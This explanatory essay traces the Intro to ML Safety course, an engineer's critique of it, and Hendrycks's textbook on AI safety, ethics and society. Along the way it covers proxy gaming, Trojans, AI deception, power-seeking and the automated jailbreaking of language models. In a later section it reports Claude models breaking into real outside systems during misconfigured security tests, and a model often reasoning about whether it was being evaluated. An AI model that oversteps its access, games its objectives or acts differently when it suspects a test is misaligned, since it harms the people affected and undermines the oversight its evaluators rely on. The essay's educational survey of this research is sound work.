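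### The eight-week virtual runs

A shorter online program that left out the introductory machine learning replaced ML Safety Scholars. The first run used recorded lectures by Hendrycks and lasted from September 26 to November 18, 2022. It had an introductory track for people new to AI safety and an advanced track for people who already knew the arguments about existential risk and wanted to learn about the research. Participants who could legally work in the United States received $1,000 for finishing.

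The launch was hurried. A commenter on the announcement noted that discussion leaders had five days to apply and students had eight, and that many of the course notes were unfinished. The organizers replied that they had taken over the program only a couple of weeks earlier and would rather run a small program than none. They added that the lectures, readings and assignments were essentially ready, because the summer students had already used them.

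Two more runs followed in 2023. The stipend fell to $500 in the spring, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Applications are now open for Intro to ML Safety Spring 2023*, and stayed there for the summer run (*Intro to ML Safety virtual program*). Summer participants chose two of four coding assignments, which covered deep learning, adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and machine ethics, so they could finish the course without doing the one on ethics. In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) counted about 100 students, researchers and engineers across the two runs but did not say how many finished. By then it was also inviting people to register their interest in a new online course based on its forthcoming textbook.

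There is no comparable evidence that universities adopted the course. One of the organizers wrote in 2022, under *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, that a version would run "in the fall at some universities", and later announcements mentioned possible in-person sections. Those sections would have been local discussion groups attached to the Center's program, not a course taught by a professor for credit. No public syllabus or timetable from 2022 or 2023 confirms that any university offered the course for credit.

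### An engineer's review

The most detailed outside criticism, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, appeared about a month after the course went online. An oil and gas engineer who had never worked in machine learning wrote it after watching the lectures and looking through the review questions. The engineer asked readers to treat the criticisms as ways a student might misinterpret the material. Woodside, who had helped create parts of the course, added replies beside many of the points. The criticism is only one person's reaction, but it shows where the explanations were unclear to an attentive student who knew a good deal about safety in another industry.

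The engineer welcomed the practical approach but found the boundaries between the four areas "rather fuzzy". For example, a model whose goals carry over reliably from training to real use could be called aligned as well as robust. In one of the review's examples, researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. This looks like a robustness failure, because the mouse did badly in unfamiliar conditions, but it is also an alignment failure, because the mouse was pursuing the wrong goal.

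A commenter on the review thought the course should have separated two kinds of robustness. A mouse in a new maze might get lost because it can no longer navigate, or it might run straight to the wrong corner because it never had the goal its trainers intended. The second failure is more worrying in a powerful system, and a few minutes on this distinction would have answered much of the engineer's question.

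The engineer also doubted that systemic safety was a safeguard in its own right. Woodside replied that some of it is, such as stopping attackers from stealing a model. He added that a thief could use a responsible developer's model irresponsibly, with catastrophic results.

The objection to the risk formula was partly about wording. The engineer argued that probability times severity separates prevention, which lowers probability, from recovery, which lowers severity. The engineer also argued that "exposure" should mean coming into contact with a hazard, whereas monitoring only reveals a hazard that is already there. But an alarm on a wet floor, like a warning sign, reveals the hazard and also helps people avoid contact with it. The engineer's stronger point was that the bow tie diagram put monitoring among the measures that limit damage after an accident, when the alarm does nothing for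 someone who has already fallen. Woodside answered that an anomaly detector could stop an AI system from being used in a dangerous situation, but that is also prevention, so the answer seems to support the engineer's point.

Another doubt was whether methods demonstrated on image classifiers would work for more powerful systems. The engineer couldn't see how training a classifier on rotated pictures would help align a future AGI. Woodside agreed, but said such methods could give insight into what robustness requires in general. Later work partly supports him. In 2023, researchers at the Center for AI Safety used automated attacks to get past the safeguards of several leading language models, including GPT-4 and Claude. This shows that searching for inputs that make a model fail is useful well beyond images, though it doesn't show that the defenses also carry over.

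Several of the exchanges were about what a technique was for:

- **Adversarial robustness.** The engineer thought that making a classifier robust was just another way of making it more capable. Woodside pointed to the accuracy that robust models give up, though he conceded that anomaly detection was more closely tied to general ability.
- **Proxy gaming.** If a model exploits a badly chosen score, the engineer asked, isn't the programmer simply at fault? Woodside gave the example of a developer who can judge a model slowly, by asking a large group of people, or cheaply, with a reward model. A detector that could tell when the two were diverging, without asking the people each time, would be valuable whoever was at fault.
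- **Trojans.** The engineer saw little connection between planted Trojans and a system that deceives its operators on purpose, which would need to understand that its trainers were trying to change it. Woodside's reply was that both involve behavior that appears only in a particular situation, so learning to detect one might help with the other.

The engineer thought the machine ethics lecture was a good overview of moral theories but couldn't see its relevance to practical safety, and regarded the ETHICS and Jiminy Cricket tests as complicated pattern recognition. Woodside did not reply to these criticisms. The last one is too harsh on Jiminy Cricket, where the artificial conscience changes what the player does as well as labelling it. Still, getting a model to follow labels in a text game is a long way from getting it to pursue the right goals in the world. The criticism matters especially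 for joint teaching because this was the course's only lecture on ethics, and an attentive student finished it without knowing why it was included.

### How much to argue for existential risk

The engineer's last major complaint was that the course never explained concretely how a catastrophe would happen. The overview of existential risk repeated earlier topics and quoted famous people. AI weapons were the clearest example, but the engineer couldn't work out how deceptive or highly persuasive AI would lead to the end of humanity. Woodside replied that the section was unfinished and should be complete by the end of the fall.

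The commenter who had raised the two kinds of robustness agreed that more examples of failure would motivate the material, but defended keeping the argument short. The commenter thought the course had two audiences, people already worried about existential risk and people interested only in the technical content. A long argument might put off the second group by suggesting that they had to accept it before working on these problems. They might also recommend the course to fewer people, so fewer would see the material on existential risk. The engineer answered that removing the chapter might be better than relying on quotations without engaging with the arguments.

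A student can work on many of these problems without any view about extinction, which supports keeping the argument about it brief. A driverless car that misreads stop signs is reason enough to study robustness. The case for brevity is weaker for topics that Hendrycks chose largely because of existential risk, such as Trojans as practice for a treacherous turn. The engineer's confusion about those topics is what one would expect if students learn the methods before hearing a full account of the danger. The prediction that a longer argument would drive skeptics away is reasonable, but nobody had tested it, and the summer program had too few skeptics to do so.

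Removing the chapter would have spared skeptical students a weak argument from authority, which could make them think there was no better one. But it would also have hidden the reason for much of the syllabus and left students little to evaluate in their final reflection.

The summer students had not relied on the lectures for those arguments, because their weekly readings included Carlsmith's much fuller case. The engineer worked from the lectures without that reading. For a technical class, a short lecture with a serious reading seems better than either a long lecture or leaving the arguments out. Woodside wrote that if he ran the program again, he would include more counterarguments, such as those of the researcher Katja Grace.

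## 2024: how the textbook AI Safety, Ethics, and Society is built

Introduction to ML Safety left most of its discussion of existential risk until the end, and the engineer who reviewed it still couldn't work out how a catastrophe would happen. Hendrycks's textbook begins with that question. Its first chapter has 48 pages on ways AI could lead to disaster, including several short stories, before the book explains how AI systems work or how to make them safer. The course required a solid background in deep learning, but readers of the book need no background in AI or philosophy and can follow the main points without the formulas.

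### One book, two dates

The book appeared online in 2024, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) announced it with a free online course for that summer. CRC Press, part of Taylor & Francis, then published it as *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, with a 2025 copyright date. The home page of Hendrycks's book dates the print edition to 2024, so citations to either year refer to the same eight chapters. The online edition also has seven appendices, on subjects such as normative ethics (theories of right and wrong) and reinforcement learning.

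The book is open access under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy and share it for noncommercial purposes, but not distribute an altered version. A teacher can give students whole chapters for free, but would need permission to circulate an updated chapter.

### Three parts, eight chapters

The page counts below come from the printed table of contents. They include each chapter's reading list and leave out the introduction, part titles, references and index.

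| Part | Chapter | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Societal-Scale Risks | 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | 48 | 9.8% |
| | 2. Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals | 64 | 13.1% |
| Safety | 3. Single-Agent Safety | 61 | 12.5% |
| | 4. Safety Engineering | 62 | 12.7% |
| | 5. Complex Systems | 41 | 8.4% |
| Ethics and Society | 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | 79 | 16.2% |
| | 7. Collective Action Problems | 84 | 17.2% |
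| | 8. Governance | 49 | 10.0% |
| Total | | 488 | |

Only chapters 2 and 3, about a quarter of the book, are mainly about AI systems themselves. Ethics and Society is the largest part, at 43 percent of the pages, but more than half of it concerns competition, cooperation and government. The longest chapter, Collective Action Problems, explains how people or companies acting in their own interest can produce a result that none of them wants. Its length fits Hendrycks's view that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

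Much of the material is older than modern AI. Hendrycks chose "time-tested" frameworks from engineering, economics, biology and international relations because research on AI risk is new and changes quickly. The same ideas can describe a person, a company, a country or an AI system, so readers should be able to apply them to dangers that nobody had described when the book came out. The drawbacks are that students see less of what AI safety researchers do day to day, and that borrowed ideas can mislead. Hendrycks begins the chapter on safety engineering by warning that safety measures copied from aircraft or nuclear weapons could leave gaps when applied to AI, and says he wants general principles instead.

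Writing for beginners has its own risks. Chapter 2 explains scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss (a measure of its error) falls as developers add training data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Hendrycks writes that doubling the parameters might cut the loss to a quarter or an eighth. But the formula on the next page of Hendrycks's book gives a very different answer:

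L = 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28) + 1.69

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Doubling N shrinks the first term by about a fifth, because 2^(−0.34) is about 0.79. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the first term is about 0.08, so doubling the model's size would lower the loss by less than 0.02. A student who skipped the formula could think that larger models improve much faster than they do.

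### Four sources of catastrophe

Chapter 1 sorts catastrophes into four groups by cause: deliberate malicious use, AI races in which competition pushes developers and governments to take risks, accidents within organizations, and rogue AIs that people can no longer control.

Malicious use is hard to prevent partly because the least cautious group can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose 20 research teams each have a model that could help someone design a virus, and each team independently has a 5 percent chance of releasing it. The chance that at least one team releases its model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. One response is to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted groups, but Hendrycks warns that this could go too far and give a government or company permanent control over everyone else.

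In a race, people may see the danger and go ahead anyway. Hendrycks imagines military leaders who think that automating their weapons carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, but that holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They might well choose to automate. His commercial examples include the Ford Pinto, which Ford rushed to market to compete with foreign carmakers and whose fuel tank could explode in a rear collision.

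Accidents can happen without an enemy or a rival. Hendrycks describes a case in which OpenAI researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting responses. While tidying the code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored what it should have discouraged. Overnight, the model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text. The mistake did little harm, but a similar one with a more powerful system might do more.

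On rogue AIs, the chapter describes proxy gaming, power-seeking, deception and "goal drift", which Hendrycks calls the most speculative of his topics. An AI's goals might drift in the way that some people come to want money for its own sake after first wanting it for what it can buy. A system that often gained resources just before earning a reward might start to pursue resources even when they no longer helped with its task.

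These dangers can also add to one another. Competition might lead a company to spend less on security, and a thief could then steal its model and sell it to terrorists. Examples like this give the engineer the concrete path that was missing in 2022. They show that a catastrophe is possible but provide little evidence of how likely it is.

### What remained of the 2022 course

The course's four technical areas filled 13 of its 23 lectures. The book covers all four in one chapter, Single-Agent Safety, which is an eighth of the total.

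| Area | Lectures in 2022 | Pages in chapter 3 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 5 | 17 | Trojans moved to robustness; no section on calibration |
| Robustness | 2 | 15 | Now includes proxy gaming and Trojans |
| Alignment | 3 | 19 | Machine ethics moved to chapter 6 |
| Systemic safety | 3 | 2 | Cooperation between AI systems moved to chapter 7 |

Robustness takes up about 3 percent of the book, and nearly half of those pages are about proxy gaming. Hendrycks introduces proxy gaming with a story from Hanoi in 1902, when French officials paid a bounty for every rat killed and accepted the tail as proof. Some residents cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. He groups proxy gaming with attacks on classifiers, as the announcement of the 2022 course had.

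The section explains why choosing a better measure rarely solves the problem. A simple measure leaves out things people care about. When YouTube recommended videos by how long people watched them, creators responded with more extreme content. Supervisors may also see too little. Human judges watching video trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball, but the claw learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding it. Even a good measure can stop working if it isn't updated as people or models learn to exploit it.

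One of the examples would also fit a lesson on fairness. An American healthcare program used past spending to estimate how sick patients were. Hospitals had spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the program rated black patients as healthier than they were. Students can see from this case that the same error, using a poor stand-in for the real goal, can cause discrimination today and might cause a much larger disaster in a more powerful system.

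Hendrycks explains attacks on models with a small example that students can work out by hand. A classifier multiplies each of ten input numbers by a weight of 1 or −1 and adds the results. The total is −3, which the classifier converts into a 5 percent chance that the input belongs to class A. An attacker who can change each number by only 0.5 moves each one in the direction that raises the total, which adds 10 × 0.5 = 5. The total becomes 2, and the chance of class A rises to 88 percent. With only one input number, a change of 0.5 would move the probability only from 88 to 82 percent. An image has thousands of pixels, so an attacker can combine thousands of changes that are each too small to notice.

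The textbook explains clearly why the attacks work, but it teaches much less about defenses than the 2022 course did. It gives adversarial training a single paragraph, and it has no section on mathematical guarantees of robustness or on the unusual conditions that had a full lecture in the course.

The monitoring pages focus more on understanding models than on measuring detectors. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (a). The model then chose (a) on other questions, and when asked to explain its wrong answers, it gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern. The example teaches students that a model's explanation can sound sensible and yet may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

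Power-seeking had one lecture in the course and gets about ten pages in the textbook. Hendrycks qualifies the common argument that almost any goal would lead a capable system to seek power, pointing out that power can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. A robot told to fetch milk quickly, for example, would do better to go to the shop than to become a billionaire first. He then borrows structural realism, a theory from international relations that says countries seek power because no higher authority will protect them. An AI system operating outside any company's or government's control could be in the same position. If the comparison holds, systems that could verify one another's intentions would have less reason to arm themselves.

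### Nines, cheese and rare disasters

Safety engineering takes up about 13 percent of the book (62 of 488 pages), about the same share as in the 2022 course (3 of 23 lectures). The chapter expands the course's risk formula and gives more practice with nines of reliability.

A driverless car with three nines of reliability gets 99.9 percent of its decisions right. On a short trip with 10 decisions, its chance of making at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 percent. On a trip with 1,000 decisions, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A fourth nine would reduce that to about 10 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of finishing the longer trip without a mistake, the car needs five nines, two for the 99 percent target and three more because 1,000 decisions is 10³.

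Hendrycks notes that nines measure only how often a system fails. A chess program and a driverless car could both have three nines, but the car's mistakes can kill people. The trip calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but fog could cause many at once.

The Swiss cheese model layers imperfect safeguards so that together they are more reliable. For AI, Hendrycks suggests layers such as red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), anomaly detection, information security and a strong safety culture. If three independent layers each miss 10 percent of dangerous events, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, get past all of them.

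But one bad decision can weaken every layer. Before the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the company had cut spending on equipment maintenance and staff training. If similar cuts raised each layer's failure rate in the example from 10 to 30 percent, 27 dangerous events in 1,000 would get through instead of 1. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. During the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, a maintenance tag covered lights that would have shown operators that a valve was closed. For reasons like these, Hendrycks repeats the course's advice to examine the whole organization as well as the part that failed.

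The chapter ends with 18 pages on tail events, more than robustness gets. Tail events are rare but have very large effects. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 accidents cost $1,000 and the other one costs $100 million. The average cost is about $101,000. But if a company has had 100 accidents, there is about a 90 percent chance that all of them cost $1,000. In that case, even with accurate records, the company will underestimate the average cost by a factor of about 100.

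That company could at least learn about the expensive accident from others in its industry. With black swans, there may be no earlier case to learn from, so it makes sense to limit the damage any failure can do. One of the chapter's design principles is to give each person or program only the access it needs for its task. An AI system that can't reach a power station's controls can't damage the station, even if it fails in an unexpected way.

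### Complex systems

Chapter 5 argues more generally against studying parts in isolation. In a complex system, the parts affect one another so much that understanding each one is not enough to predict the whole. Hendrycks gives the example of uranium, which does very little in small amounts but starts a chain reaction when enough of it is in one place. Similarly, researchers might understand every artificial neuron in a large model and still be unable to predict how the model will behave.

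The idea also applies to the people around the technology. Officials in Hanoi treated rats as a simple problem and offered a bounty for them, but residents adapted by breeding rats. A rule for AI developers could fail in the same way if companies learned to satisfy its wording but not its purpose. Regulators would therefore need to keep checking a rule's results after introducing it.

The Center for AI Safety describes the chapter as providing a "useful vocabulary", which fairly describes both its value and its limits. Calling a model a complex system is a good reason to distrust simple predictions about it. But engineers can't tell from the label which failure to expect, and students get nothing from it as easy to calculate as nines of reliability. The chapter is most useful as a reason to test systems under conditions close to real use.

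### Competition between developers

The game theory in chapter 7 explains why developers might race even if all of them would prefer not to. Hendrycks spends about eight pages on the prisoner's dilemma and another fifteen on the version with repeated play.

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to test a new model fully or release it early. If both test, each gains 3. If only one releases early, it wins most of the customers and gains 4, while the other gains 1. If both release early, they share the market and the extra danger, and each gains 2. A company therefore does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. It gains 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival releases early. So both companies release early and gain 2 each, although each would have gained 3 if both had tested.

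Repetition can change the result. Suppose each company tests until its rival releases early, then releases early in every later round. Let w be the chance of another round. A company that keeps testing can expect to gain 3/(1 − w) in total. One that releases early first gains 4 now and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Testing is the better choice when w is greater than one half. Repeated contact may therefore be enough to keep ordinary companies careful, but cooperation is harder if a developer believes, rightly or wrongly, that the first company to build a very powerful system will win for good, because that developer expects few later rounds.

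The conclusion depends on the numbers. If releasing early were so dangerous that the company doing it alone gained only 2.5, a company that trusted its rival to test would want to test too. The game would then be the stag hunt from the 2022 course, in which the main problem is trust. Whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma thus depends on how much of the risk they would bear themselves, which game theory alone can't determine. If evidence about a danger convinced developers that they would be among the victims, it might do more to slow a race than a treaty would.

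The chapter then covers bargaining theory, which tries to explain why rivals go to war when a deal would leave both better off. Hendrycks discusses two common explanations, that neither side can trust the other to keep its promises and that they disagree about who would win. Another 13 pages expand the 2022 lecture on natural selection among AI systems.

### Governance

Chapter 8 covers what companies and governments could do about these problems. It discusses corporate governance in about four pages, national policy in eight and international agreements in nine. The national policies include safety standards, making developers legally liable for harm, special taxes and public ownership.

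One of the main choices is how widely to share access to powerful AI. Wide access lets more people benefit from it but also lets more people misuse it. Narrow access reduces that danger but increases the risk, described in chapter 1, that a small group could gain lasting control.

The chapter ends with compute governance, which means regulating AI through the computing power it requires. Hendrycks argues that this is easier than regulating data or software because computing hardware is physical, its owner can keep others from using it, and regulators can measure it. For example, a government can count the chips in a data center more easily than it can find every copy of a program. The approach also fits the game theory in chapter 7, since two countries are more likely to keep an agreement to limit AI training if each can check what the other is doing.

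### Do the parts connect?

Hendrycks matches each source of catastrophe to a later chapter: malicious use to Governance, the AI race to Collective Action Problems, organizational risks to Safety Engineering, and rogue AIs to Single-Agent Safety. Elsewhere he also matches organizational risks to Complex Systems. He calls the matching "imperfect". For example, a reader who turned only to Governance for malicious use would learn about restricting access to models but miss the technical defenses in chapter 3. These include making models harder to trick into giving dangerous help, and "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge such as how to make a biological weapon.

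After the background in chapter 2, every chapter except the one on ethics corresponds to a source of catastrophe. Hendrycks says that the choice of values for AI systems can make many of the risks better or worse. That is reasonable, but the chapter still fits the book's structure less closely than the others do.

The textbook connects its topics best in the details. Chapter 3 covers how to control a system and leaves the question of which values it should have to chapter 6. Chapter 4 uses the moral parliament from the 2022 course as an example of redundancy. A system that consults several moral theories is less likely to do something terrible because one of them gave a bad answer, much as a second brake protects against the first one failing. Proxy gaming appears in the overview, in the robustness section and as an exercise in reducing risk.

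Students will see these connections only if they read enough of the book. Hendrycks describes the chapters as "somewhat modular", so readers can choose among them, which makes the book easier to fit into an existing course. But students who read only chapter 3 would learn how to control an AI system without asking who should control it or for what purpose. The 2022 course was more tightly organized in that respect, because its risk formula gave every technical unit a defined role.

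### What has dated

The book's frameworks have held up better than its descriptions of AI. Hendrycks mentions ChaosGPT, a 2023 program whose users told it to destroy humanity, and reassures readers that it could not plan far ahead or hack computers. Current models can do both. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet.

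The older Swiss cheese model is also useful for explaining these incidents, because more than one layer of defense failed: first the isolation around the tests, then the models' caution, as they discounted signs that the systems were real. The incidents fit less neatly into the four sources of catastrophe because they combined an organizational accident with reckless behavior by the models.

AI systems have already become more aware that someone is testing them, which Hendrycks writes may happen "in the future." The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This awareness weakens the "honey pot" test in chapter 3, in which testers try to convince a system that nobody is watching. Hendrycks did foresee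 that sophisticated models might detect such tests, and recommended examining their internal workings as well.

The book also treats automatic repair of insecure code as a future possibility. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that by November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades software changes by whether the project's maintainer would accept them.

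The textbook's discussion of when AI might match people at nearly all mental tasks needs a more careful update. Hendrycks cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047. Experts still give distant dates for broad milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. But progress on particular tasks has been much faster than that date might suggest. The evaluator METR found in November 2026 that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

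Teachers can correct most of this by adding recent readings. There is also a free Coursera course, which the home page of Hendrycks's book describes as "abridged and updated". The course's three modules cover what AI can do, the major risks, and governance, with no separate module on safety engineering or ethics.

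## What the textbook counts as ethics and what it leaves out

The free online course has no ethics module, but the printed textbook has a long chapter called Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics. Nearly all of it is about what goals people should give an AI system. Hendrycks begins with seven common answers: an AI system should do what you tell it, promote what you choose, do what is fair, follow a democratic process, work out what is moral, do what is objectively good for you, or make people happy. Each sounds reasonable, but many conflict. If a smoker asks an assistant to order cigarettes, one that follows instructions will order them, but one that promotes the smoker's health may refuse.

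Ethics courses more often cover how developers, companies and governments should behave. This chapter discusses those topics mainly where they help answer the question about goals, so it largely expands on the single machine ethics lecture in the 2022 course.

### Law

The first proposal is to make AI systems obey the law. Citizens of a democracy can change the law, which gives it a legitimacy that no single moral theory has. The law also combines rules with standards. A rule, such as "Anyone who drives faster than 70 miles an hour pays $200", is hard to misread, but it punishes a driver who speeds up to avoid a pedestrian. A standard, such as "Anyone who drives unreasonably pays a fine in proportion to the danger", covers cases lawmakers didn't foresee, but it depends on a judge's opinion. Hendrycks suggests using rules where an AI system might misinterpret an instruction, and standards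 where it might follow the instruction's wording but defeat its purpose.

However, the law leaves many decisions open. In the United States, people generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger, even when they could do so easily and safely, so a robot that only obeyed the law could watch someone drown. Laws can also be immoral, as those that permitted slavery were. Many laws also depend on what a person knew or intended, concepts that may make no sense for a machine. Hendrycks therefore treats obeying the law as a minimum.

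### Fairness

The section on fairness, about 11 pages long, is the part of the chapter closest to an ordinary ethics course. Its main case is COMPAS, a program that more than 100 American jurisdictions have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS's mistakes followed the same racial pattern as those of the parole software described earlier. The program is also secret, and one lawsuit argued that this violated defendants' right to due process.

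Bias can enter at any stage. Amazon trained a program to screen job applicants using its past hiring decisions, which favored men, and the program marked down résumés that mentioned women's colleges. Removing gender from the data does not solve this, because a model can still infer gender from details such as the college. Data can also misrepresent the world. News reports cover shark attacks more than cancer deaths, and Western face recognition datasets often contain many more light-skinned than dark-skinned people. The workers who label the data may add their own prejudices.

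Other biases come from the people who use a system. They may trust a program over a person even when the program is wrong, or notice only the results that confirm what they already believe. A biased decision can also bias later ones. If a program denies loans to poorer applicants, they stay poor, and a later program learns from records that seem to justify the refusals.

Hendrycks defines bias so broadly that it covers almost any systematic fault. His examples include a news feed that promotes inflammatory posts to increase engagement, and an AI video game player that harms innocent characters because nothing in its training discouraged it. Both are real problems, but neither has to involve treating one group worse than another. Students could learn a less exact definition of bias than an auditor would need.

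The section then lists five broad ideas of fairness, such as treating similar people alike and using consistent procedures, and three definitions that a programmer can test. Statistical parity means a program makes positive decisions at the same rate for each group. Equalized odds means its false positive and false negative rates are the same for each group. Calibration, which the 2022 course also taught, means the program's predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. As a test of fairness, calibration has to hold within each group.

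An example shows why these definitions conflict. Suppose a program labels 100 people in each of two groups "high risk" or "low risk", and 40 people in group A would reoffend, compared with 20 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, would reoffend | 36 | 12 |
| High risk, would not reoffend | 24 | 8 |
| Low risk, would reoffend | 4 | 8 |
| Low risk, would not reoffend | 36 | 72 |

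The program is calibrated because, in both groups, 60 percent of the people it labels high risk would reoffend, as would 10 percent of those it labels low risk. But it falls far short of equalized odds. In group A, it wrongly labels as high risk 24 of the 60 people who would not reoffend, or 40 percent, compared with 8 of 80, or 10 percent, in group B.

Suppose the developer gives group B the same error rates as group A. The program now catches 18 of group B's 20 reoffenders and wrongly flags 32 of the other 80 people. Only 36 percent of the 50 people labeled high-risk in group B would reoffend, compared with still 60 percent in group A. A judge who treated the label the same way for both groups would be too harsh on group B.

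Better programming can reduce the conflict but can't remove it. Let p be the share of a group that would reoffend, c the share of reoffenders the program catches and f the share of other people it wrongly flags. The share of high-risk labels that are correct is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

If c and f are the same for both groups, this share is still higher in the group with the higher p, unless f is zero. If f is zero, the low-risk label has the same problem unless c is 1, in which case the program makes no mistakes.

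Hendrycks gives this result, which he calls the impossibility theorem, without numbers or a proof. He writes that no classifier can satisfy all three definitions unless the outcome it predicts is equally common in each group or its predictions are perfect. The second exception is wrong because a perfect program would label 40 people in group A and 20 in group B as high risk, which satisfies the other two definitions but not statistical parity.

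The theorem explains much of the argument over COMPAS. Critics pointed to the tool's error rates, its makers replied that it was calibrated, and both could be right. The theorem can't show which test matters more, and it takes the reoffending rates as given. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behavior, bias may account for part of the difference between 40 and 20.

Fairness methods also have practical limits. Making a model fairer often makes it less accurate, though researchers have made some healthcare models fairer with little loss of accuracy. A method that works in one setting can fail in another. For example, removing gender from a program that matched donated organs to patients still left women at a disadvantage, because the program used body size and a blood measurement that differ between the sexes. People also disagree about what is fair, and often judge a decision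 more harshly if it comes from a statistical model.

One technical remedy is to train a second network to guess a person's race from the first network's outputs, and to penalize the first whenever the guess is right. If the second network does no better than chance, the outputs contain no information about race, which amounts to statistical parity. A developer who uses this method has therefore chosen statistical parity over the other two definitions, although Hendrycks does not say so.

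He does warn that technical fixes are not enough, and recommends independent audits, gradual release and design work that includes the people a system will affect. A hospital could ask nurses, doctors and patients to help revise a note-taking assistant before adopting it. Corrections can also introduce new biases. For example, an older OpenAI moderation system flagged negative comments about liberals as hateful but allowed identical comments about conservatives.

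This is a good short survey, and it fills the largest gap in the 2022 course, which did not teach students how to compare a program's errors across groups. It contains no worked calculation, though, and students who skip the chapter's reading list will learn what an audit is but not how to do one.

### Markets and inequality

Since businesses pay for most AI development, the next proposal is to let the market decide what AI systems do. Hendrycks explains an economic theorem that supports this idea. Under strict conditions, free trade leads to a result in which nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. Buyers and sellers need perfect information, no company can be large enough to set prices, and nobody's consumption can affect anyone else.

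AI could make such failures worse. Suppose a customer would pay up to $20 for a book that the seller would sell for as little as $10. At a price of $15, each gains $5. If the seller has an AI system that can work out the customer's limit, it can charge $20 and keep the whole gain. The total gain is still $10, so a system designed to maximize the total would rate the two prices equally.

A company may also take risks whose harms would fall on other people. Hendrycks imagines a company that could multiply its profits a thousandfold by building a system with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The worst financial result for the company is bankruptcy, so it may accept a gamble that most people would reject.

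The pages on inequality are mostly about the United States. An American who earned $65,000 in 2018 would have earned about $100,000 if inequality had stayed at its 1975 level. AI could widen the gap if it replaces workers, because its owners would receive income that used to go to wages. The standard view in economics, however, is that better machines make workers more productive and raise their pay. The section has no data on which effect AI has had so far, so teachers will need to add some.

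### Wellbeing, preferences and happiness

After rejecting law, fairness and markets as complete answers, Hendrycks considers AI systems that aim directly at human wellbeing. He compares three theories of wellbeing, which imply different behavior for a chatbot. If wellbeing is pleasure, the chatbot should entertain people and help them enjoy their lives. If it is getting what you want, the chatbot might do whatever keeps people coming back, which could mean making them addicted. If it is having things that are good for you whether or not you want them, the chatbot might push its users to learn more and finish their projects.

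The second theory raises the problem of how to tell what people want. One guide is their choices, but a smoker may want to quit, and a chess player may choose losing moves while trying to win. Another is to ask them, as developers do when training many chatbots. But people may give answers that sound admirable, for example by exaggerating how much they recycle. A third approach is to work out what someone would want if they were fully informed. Hendrycks gives the example of a country music fan whose "idealized" preference is opera, but who is miserable listening to it. A machine that corrects people's mistakes in this way can end up overruling them.

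Happiness seems simpler to aim for, and researchers have trained models to estimate it. One model gave a score of −4.6 to pulling a lever to divert a runaway train so that it hits one person, and −7.9 to letting the train hit three people. Such scores could help a system reject dangerous suggestions. Amazon's Alexa once told a 10-year-old girl to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger, and the model scored that action at −6.

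A system that only maximized pleasure might go badly wrong, for example by stimulating people's brains directly and leaving the rest of their lives unchanged. Most people dislike that idea, which suggests they value more than pleasure. The same section has a two-page note on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. The note recommends training models to express preferences about their own wellbeing.

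### Adding up wellbeing

Even a perfect measure of one person's wellbeing would not settle how to weigh that person's wellbeing against another's. Economists do this with a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's wellbeing into a single number for society. Hendrycks gives the example of a three-person town that can afford one project. The columns for Ana, Ben and Cara below show Hendrycks's wellbeing scores, and the last three columns show the results of applying different formulas to those scores.

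| Project | Ana | Ben | Cara | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 | 192 | 4 |
| Education program | 8 | 6 | 5 | 19 | **240** | **5** |
| Park | 3 | 7 | 10 | **20** | 210 | 3 |

A utilitarian adds the scores and builds the park. Under the "maximin" rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, only the worst-off person's score counts, which favors the education program. Multiplying the scores is a compromise, because one very low score pulls down the whole product, and it also favors the education program.

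One formula connects all three rules:

W = (w₁^(1−γ) + w₂^(1−γ) + … + wₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

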